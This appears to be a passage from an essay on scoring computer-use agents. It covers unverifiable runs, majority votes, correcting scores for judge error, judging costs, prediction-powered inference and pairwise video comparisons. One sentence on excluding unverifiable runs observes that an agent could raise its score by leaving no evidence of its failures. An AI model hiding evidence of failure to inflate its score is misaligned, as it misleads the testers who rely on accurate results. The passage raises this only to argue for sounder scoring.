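This problem grows as agents do less of their work with the mouse. Li and colleagues' agent used typed commands or scripts for 14.3% of its actions on OSWorld, but for 54.0% of its actions in tasks that involved the operating system itself. A recording of the desktop may show little or none of this work. Settings can change, files can disappear from folders that aren't open, and an upload can fail after the video ends.

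Judges benefit from access to more than the recording. Lù and colleagues' experts could open the website and inspect the page's structure when the screenshots were not enough. SIMA's and MMAC-Copilot's judges apparently had only the video.

Missing evidence is sometimes the agent's fault. Rosset and colleagues' guidelines give the example of an agent asked for the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference with two divisions. The agent fails because it looks at only one division and so lacks the evidence it needs. But an agent is allowed to report that a business has no online booking if it finds no sign of it on any page and the business isn't commonly known to offer it.

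Even with rules like these, it can be unclear how much evidence is enough. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents base their answers on what they have seen, compared a model judge with people on 126 runs. The two nearly always agreed on the outcome, and most disagreements were about whether the agent had seen enough evidence. In one case, a person and one model accepted an answer based on search results, while two other models judged the evidence insufficient because the agent had not opened the city's own alerts page.

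### A verdict of "unverifiable"

When a recording doesn't capture the necessary evidence, judges can't honestly call a run a success or a failure. In their test of COGENT, Chi and colleagues allowed a third verdict, "unverifiable", for runs where the record didn't establish whether the agent had achieved the goal. Reviewers used it for 8 of 129 runs.

| Agent, on 43 Windows tasks | Successes | Failures | Unverifiable | Reported success rate | Rate if all unverifiable runs succeeded |
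|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 24 | 15 | 4 | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary computer-use agent | 20 | 21 | 2 | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Same agent, told to act like a user | 19 | 22 | 2 | 44.2% | 48.8% |

Chi and colleagues list these runs separately from failures but include them in the total when calculating success rates. The last two columns therefore give the lowest and highest rates that fit the evidence. COGENT comes first either way, but the order of the other two agents depends on what happened in four runs.

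All eight unverifiable runs came from four tasks, and one task was unverifiable for all three agents. This suggests that the tasks, or the way the team recorded them, made many of these runs unverifiable. If judges mark such runs as unverifiable rather than as failures, the team can see which tasks need an automatic check or more saved evidence.

A simpler policy is to fail any run that leaves the judge in doubt. Li and colleagues use it for the model that decides whether their agent may stop. It makes sense there because a wrong "fail" often adds only a few steps. Using it for scoring would penalise agents that work through commands, since less of what they do is visible. Leaving unverifiable runs out of the total would instead raise COGENT's success rate to 61.5%, and an agent could improve its score by leaving no evidence of its failures.

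The main objection to a third verdict is that judges could use it to avoid difficult decisions. Testers can discourage this by requiring judges to name the missing evidence and by checking whether some judges use the verdict much more than others. Naming the missing evidence also helps testers look for it elsewhere. If a judge writes that the recording doesn't show whether the agent saved the file, testers can open the file to check, provided they kept a copy of the machine as the agent left it.

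## How many judges to use and what it costs

DeepMind typically had five people rate each SIMA recording that needed human judgement. Abi Raad and colleagues call this their slowest and most expensive method, but don't give its cost where they describe it. For the price of five ratings of one recording, a team could get one rating each of five recordings.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each judge is right with probability p and the judges make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

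p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, this comes to 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. With five judges, at least three have to be right:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. Going from one judge to three removes most of the errors, and going from three to five removes most of the rest. Voting removes a smaller share of the errors when judges are less accurate. A majority of five is right only 84% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, and only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, which is worse than using one judge.

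Testers can get these results for less by stopping once the vote is settled. Rosset and colleagues had two outside annotators judge each run and a third person break ties. This gives the same verdict as three judges, because a third judge can't overturn two who agree. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of recordings, so this method needs an average of 2.18 ratings per recording instead of three. A best-of-five vote that stops when one side has three votes needs about 3.3 ratings.

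### When judges share a blind spot

The formulas fail if the same recordings mislead every judge. In each row of this table, a single judge is right 90% of the time, but the mistakes arise in different ways from row to row.

| How the mistakes arise | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any recording | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 5% of recordings mislead everyone, and other mistakes are independent | 90% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
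| A fifth of recordings are a coin toss, and the rest are obvious | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One recording in eight misleads four judges out of five, and the rest are obvious | 90% | 88.8% | 88.2% |

Real judges seem to share blind spots. After seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts, Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed 34 of their own, nearly all to failures, but the number of runs they disagreed on fell only from 22 to 18. If the changes had only settled disagreements, few or none would have remained, so the counts imply that on roughly a dozen runs both annotators had first passed the run and then at least one changed to failure. If those changes were corrections, a third judge with the same habits would probably have passed many of the same runs.

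More people can't fix this kind of error, but better evidence might, such as a look at the saved file.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

Testers who know how often their judges are wrong can correct the overall score without knowing which verdicts are wrong. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that judges pass, and specificity is the share of real failures that judges fail. If the true success rate is t, the observed rate is:

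observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose judges pass 60% of an agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The agent's true success rate is then (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. In 100 runs, judges would pass about 51 of the 53 successes and wrongly pass about 9 of the 47 failures, for a total of 60.

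The same calculation works for a model judge. Microsoft labelled runs of its Fara-7B agent on WebTailBench, and on those runs the Universal Verifier had a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.99. It scored Fara-7B at 23.2% on the full benchmark, which corrects to about 33%. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 39.9%, which corrects to about 58% with the same error rates. But Microsoft measured those rates only on Fara-7B. If the verifier passed 85% of the GPT-5 agent's successes, that agent's corrected score would be 46%, and its lead would be 13 points instead of 25.

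Small errors in the two rates also matter. In the example with 60% observed, a specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.80 would lower the corrected score from 53.3% to 50%, and 0.85 would raise it to about 56%. Estimating specificity to within five points takes more than 50 known failures, because 50 leave a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of nearly six points. The formula can also produce a negative success rate, which means either that chance played a large part or that the error rates don't apply to the agent.

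The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, also shows how much judging errors shrink the difference between two agents. Here it is 0.75, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. The correction restores the gap but enlarges the random error in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the comparison more certain.

### More judges or more tasks

A team with money for 500 ratings could have five judges for each of 100 tasks or one judge for each of 500. If the verdicts are right, the standard error of a success rate t measured on n tasks is:

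√(t(1 − t) / n)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and 2.2 points for 500. Adding judges can't reduce this error, which comes from the choice of tasks and random variation in the agent's performance on them.

But single judges make more mistakes, which can bias the score. The next table gives the typical total error, combining bias and chance, for independent judges who are right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. The last column assumes the testers know this accuracy and apply the correction.

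| True success rate | 100 tasks, majority of five | 500 tasks, one judge, uncorrected | 500 tasks, one judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 4.1 points | 6.3 points | 2.5 points |

When the agent's true success rate is 50%, wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, so the single judge does well even without a correction. At 80%, the single judge's mistakes lower the score to 74%, and five judges on fewer tasks give a more accurate estimate. With the correction, one judge on more tasks is more accurate in both cases. A team that can afford extra ratings should use some of them to measure judges' error rates on recordings with known answers before it pays for five judges on every task.

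Even with one judge per task, testers should divide the recordings at random among several people. If one strict person judged all 500 tasks, that strictness would affect every verdict. Random assignment also keeps any one agent from getting all the lenient judges.

### When extra judges are worth paying for

The argument for more tasks holds only if more tasks are available. MMAC-Copilot's VIBench seems to have had only about 46, and a team can't easily invent hundreds of sensible requests for one video-meeting application. Once the tasks run out, extra ratings and repeated runs are among the few ways left to improve the result.

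Extra judges are also more worthwhile when runs are expensive. Suppose again that judges are independently right 90% of the time, the agent succeeds in about half its runs, and the testers correct for errors. For a fixed budget, three judges per run are better than one when a run costs more than about four times as much as a rating. Five are better than three only when a run costs more than about 21 times as much as a rating.

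In the *OSWorld-Pro* tests, the model fees for one task ranged from $0.15 for Qwen 3.8 27B to $9.56 for GPT-5.6-Sol. If a rating cost 75 cents, one judge would be enough for the Qwen agent and three would make sense for GPT-5.6-Sol. Including the cost of writing the task and renting the machine would justify using more judges. Long recordings would justify using fewer, because each rating would cost more.

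Collecting several verdicts per recording, at least in a pilot, also helps reveal ambiguous instructions. Five independent judges with 90% accuracy would split three to two on only about 8% of recordings. If judges repeatedly split that way on a task such as "make a pile of rocks", the testers should probably rewrite the task, since a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity.

Extra judges also help when mistakes could hide a small difference between agents and the testers have no reliable error rates to correct for them. If two agents fail in different ways, a single correction for both may be wrong, as with the GPT-5 agent above. Adding judges reduces independent mistakes for each agent, and the testers don't have to estimate how common those mistakes are.

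### A budget for human judging

A hypothetical test with 200 tasks, three agents and one run per task produces 600 recordings. If each recording gets five ratings and each rating takes three minutes, judging takes 600 × 5 × 3 = 9,000 minutes, or 150 hours.

Recent papers give little information about what those hours cost. Rosset and colleagues say that their outside annotators earned more than the local minimum wage. *BEDD* gives the most detailed prices. Its organisers, who collected their data between November 2022 and January 2023, offered $3.75 for each comparison of two Minecraft videos. They expected a comparison to take 15 minutes, which works out to $15 an hour, but judges took 5.12 minutes on average and so earned about $44 an hour.

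The table shows what the hypothetical test would cost at both rates. The standard errors are for one agent with a 50% success rate, assuming independent judges with 90% accuracy and a correction for their errors.

| Judging method | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $44 an hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings each | 150 | $2,250 | $6,600 | 3.6 points |
| Three ratings each | 90 | $1,350 | $3,960 | 3.7 points |
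| Two ratings, with a third to break ties | 65 | $980 | $2,880 | 3.7 points |
| One rating each | 30 | $450 | $1,320 | 4.4 points |

Going from three ratings to five adds 60 hours and barely changes the precision. Even with five ratings, two agents could differ by nearly 10 points through chance alone, although this margin would be somewhat smaller if both tend to succeed on the same tasks.

These figures leave out recruitment, training and checking. If the testers had to pay five newcomers to reach SIMA's 16-hour threshold, those 80 hours would cost more than the judging under the tie-break method. The three-minute viewing time is also a guess. DeepMind's annotators needed about a minute for a short Playhouse recording, while the annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent 5 to 20 hours on each task because they labelled every step. That project took more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks, which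 would have cost at least $75,000 at $15 an hour.

### What a model judge costs

The Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. It uses 47 to rate the screenshots for relevance, 10 to examine the most relevant ones, and the other eight to write the criteria, score the run and look for side effects. If the calls averaged about 1.2 cents each, checking a run would cost about as much as one three-minute human rating at $15 an hour. Many of the calls can run at the same time, and a smaller, cheaper model can handle the relevance ratings.

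Voting is also cheaper for a model. The verifier can repeat only its last three scoring steps and take the majority verdict, so five votes would need 77 calls, compared with 65 for one. This can reduce random variation, but the votes will usually share any blind spot because they come from the same model and rely on the same selected evidence.

*OSWorld-Pro* reports the cost of using a model judge that labels every step of a run in one request. With GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, judging all 305 tasks cost $249.60, or about 82 cents each. It matched the human labels on whether the agent had completed each intermediate goal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller model, cost $15.45 and matched 91.2% of the time. The best model was much weaker at recognising when a goal was impossible, so using a model to save money is riskier for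 that judgement.

### A model for every run and experts for a sample

A team doesn't have to choose between a cheap model and expensive experts. It can have the model score every run, have experts score a random sample, and use the average difference between them to correct the total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For N runs, of which experts judge n, the estimate is:

estimated success rate = (model's average over all N runs) + (average of expert verdict − model verdict over the n sampled runs)

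Each verdict is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and the model passes 620. Experts then judge 100 of those runs, chosen at random. The model passes eight that the experts fail and fails two that they pass. The expert verdict minus the model's averages (2 − 8) / 100, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 62% − 6%, or 56%.

The combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. With the 100 expert verdicts alone, it would be 5 points, and experts would have to judge about 220 runs to match the combined estimate. Adding the model's verdicts reduces the standard error because they account for most of the variation between runs, so the experts only have to measure the model's error.

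This method uses a separate sample of runs from each agent, whereas the correction for sensitivity and specificity borrows error rates from another set of runs. It therefore works even if the model grades one agent more harshly than another. The sample must be random. If experts look only at runs that seem suspicious, the average difference will not apply to the rest unless the testers adjust for how they chose the runs. The experts' own errors, including any they share, remain in the result.

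In the hypothetical budget, experts could judge 50 of each agent's 200 recordings once, which would take 7.5 hours in total. If we assume the expert verdicts are correct and the model disagrees with them on 10% of recordings, the standard error would be about 5.2 points. Having experts judge all 200 would reduce it to 3.5 points but take 30 hours.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a model judge's raw scores. In one demonstration, a model judge had "substantial agreement" with people, but its scores still showed a clear difference between conditions that did not actually differ. Even when a judge agrees well with people on average, a comparison can mislead if the remaining errors favour one condition.

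Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and one example uses 25 for 80 items. The paper's rule of thumb is that the model is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.64 in the example with 1,000 runs.

By this rule, the Universal Verifier's usefulness depends on whose labels are right. Its published error rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.46 with Microsoft's labels. On the Browserbase runs, the squared correlation is around 0.4 with the labels annotators gave after seeing its verdicts, but only about 0.18 with the labels they gave beforehand. For WebVoyager's original judge on the Microsoft runs, it is about 0.10. PPI++, a newer version of the method, gives a weak model less weight, so the estimate relies more on the experts.

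Prediction-powered inference dates from 2023, and researchers have since applied it widely to AI evaluation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to ranking language models when earlier results determine which pair people compare next. No published test of computer-use agents appears to have used it, although several have collected suitable data. For example, MobileGym's developers checked 118 real-phone runs by hand. If those runs had been a random sample from a larger test, Qwen3.6-Plus's eight wrong passes and four wrong failures would have given a correction of −3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9. A sample of that size would leave it unclear whether the model passed too many runs overall.

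### Comparing videos in pairs

Testers can show a judge two recordings of the same task and ask which agent did better, instead of asking whether each run succeeded. BASALT, the Minecraft contest whose judges needed only 5 hours of experience, used this method for tasks such as building and photographing a waterfall, where success is partly a matter of taste. Both recordings started from the same place in the same Minecraft world, and judges could also call a draw.

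A rating system called TrueSkill turned the answers into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the result is surprising or the agent is new. The website chose the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most, so judges spent little time on contests with an obvious winner.

The 2022 contest collected 3,049 valid comparisons of 17 players: 13 teams' agents, two simple baselines and two human experts. Judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per valid comparison. These are some of the scores, after the organisers put the four tasks on a common scale and averaged them:

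| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best agent | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 0.13 |
| Baseline that imitates people | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The method can distinguish between two successes or two failures, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. Judges may also find it easier to say which of two half-finished houses is better than to decide whether either one counts as a house.

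Comparisons were expensive, however. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the plan for the first contest, gives an expected cost of about $100 per submission for human judging, and reserves it for the final scores for that reason. Judging in 2022 worked out at about $870 per player, though each comparison also included detailed questions about the videos. The organisers discarded another 417 answers, about one in eight, as poor quality. Milani and colleagues also report that around 10 of the 65 judges gave more than 100 answers each. Those judges therefore supplied at least a third of the data, so any habits they shared could have affected the ranking.

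The scores are also relative. If two agents both fail to turn on a camera, a judge can still prefer one of them, and TrueSkill will raise its score. A developer can use such a ranking to find out which version of an agent is better, but a user who wants to know how often the agent will turn on the camera needs a success rate.
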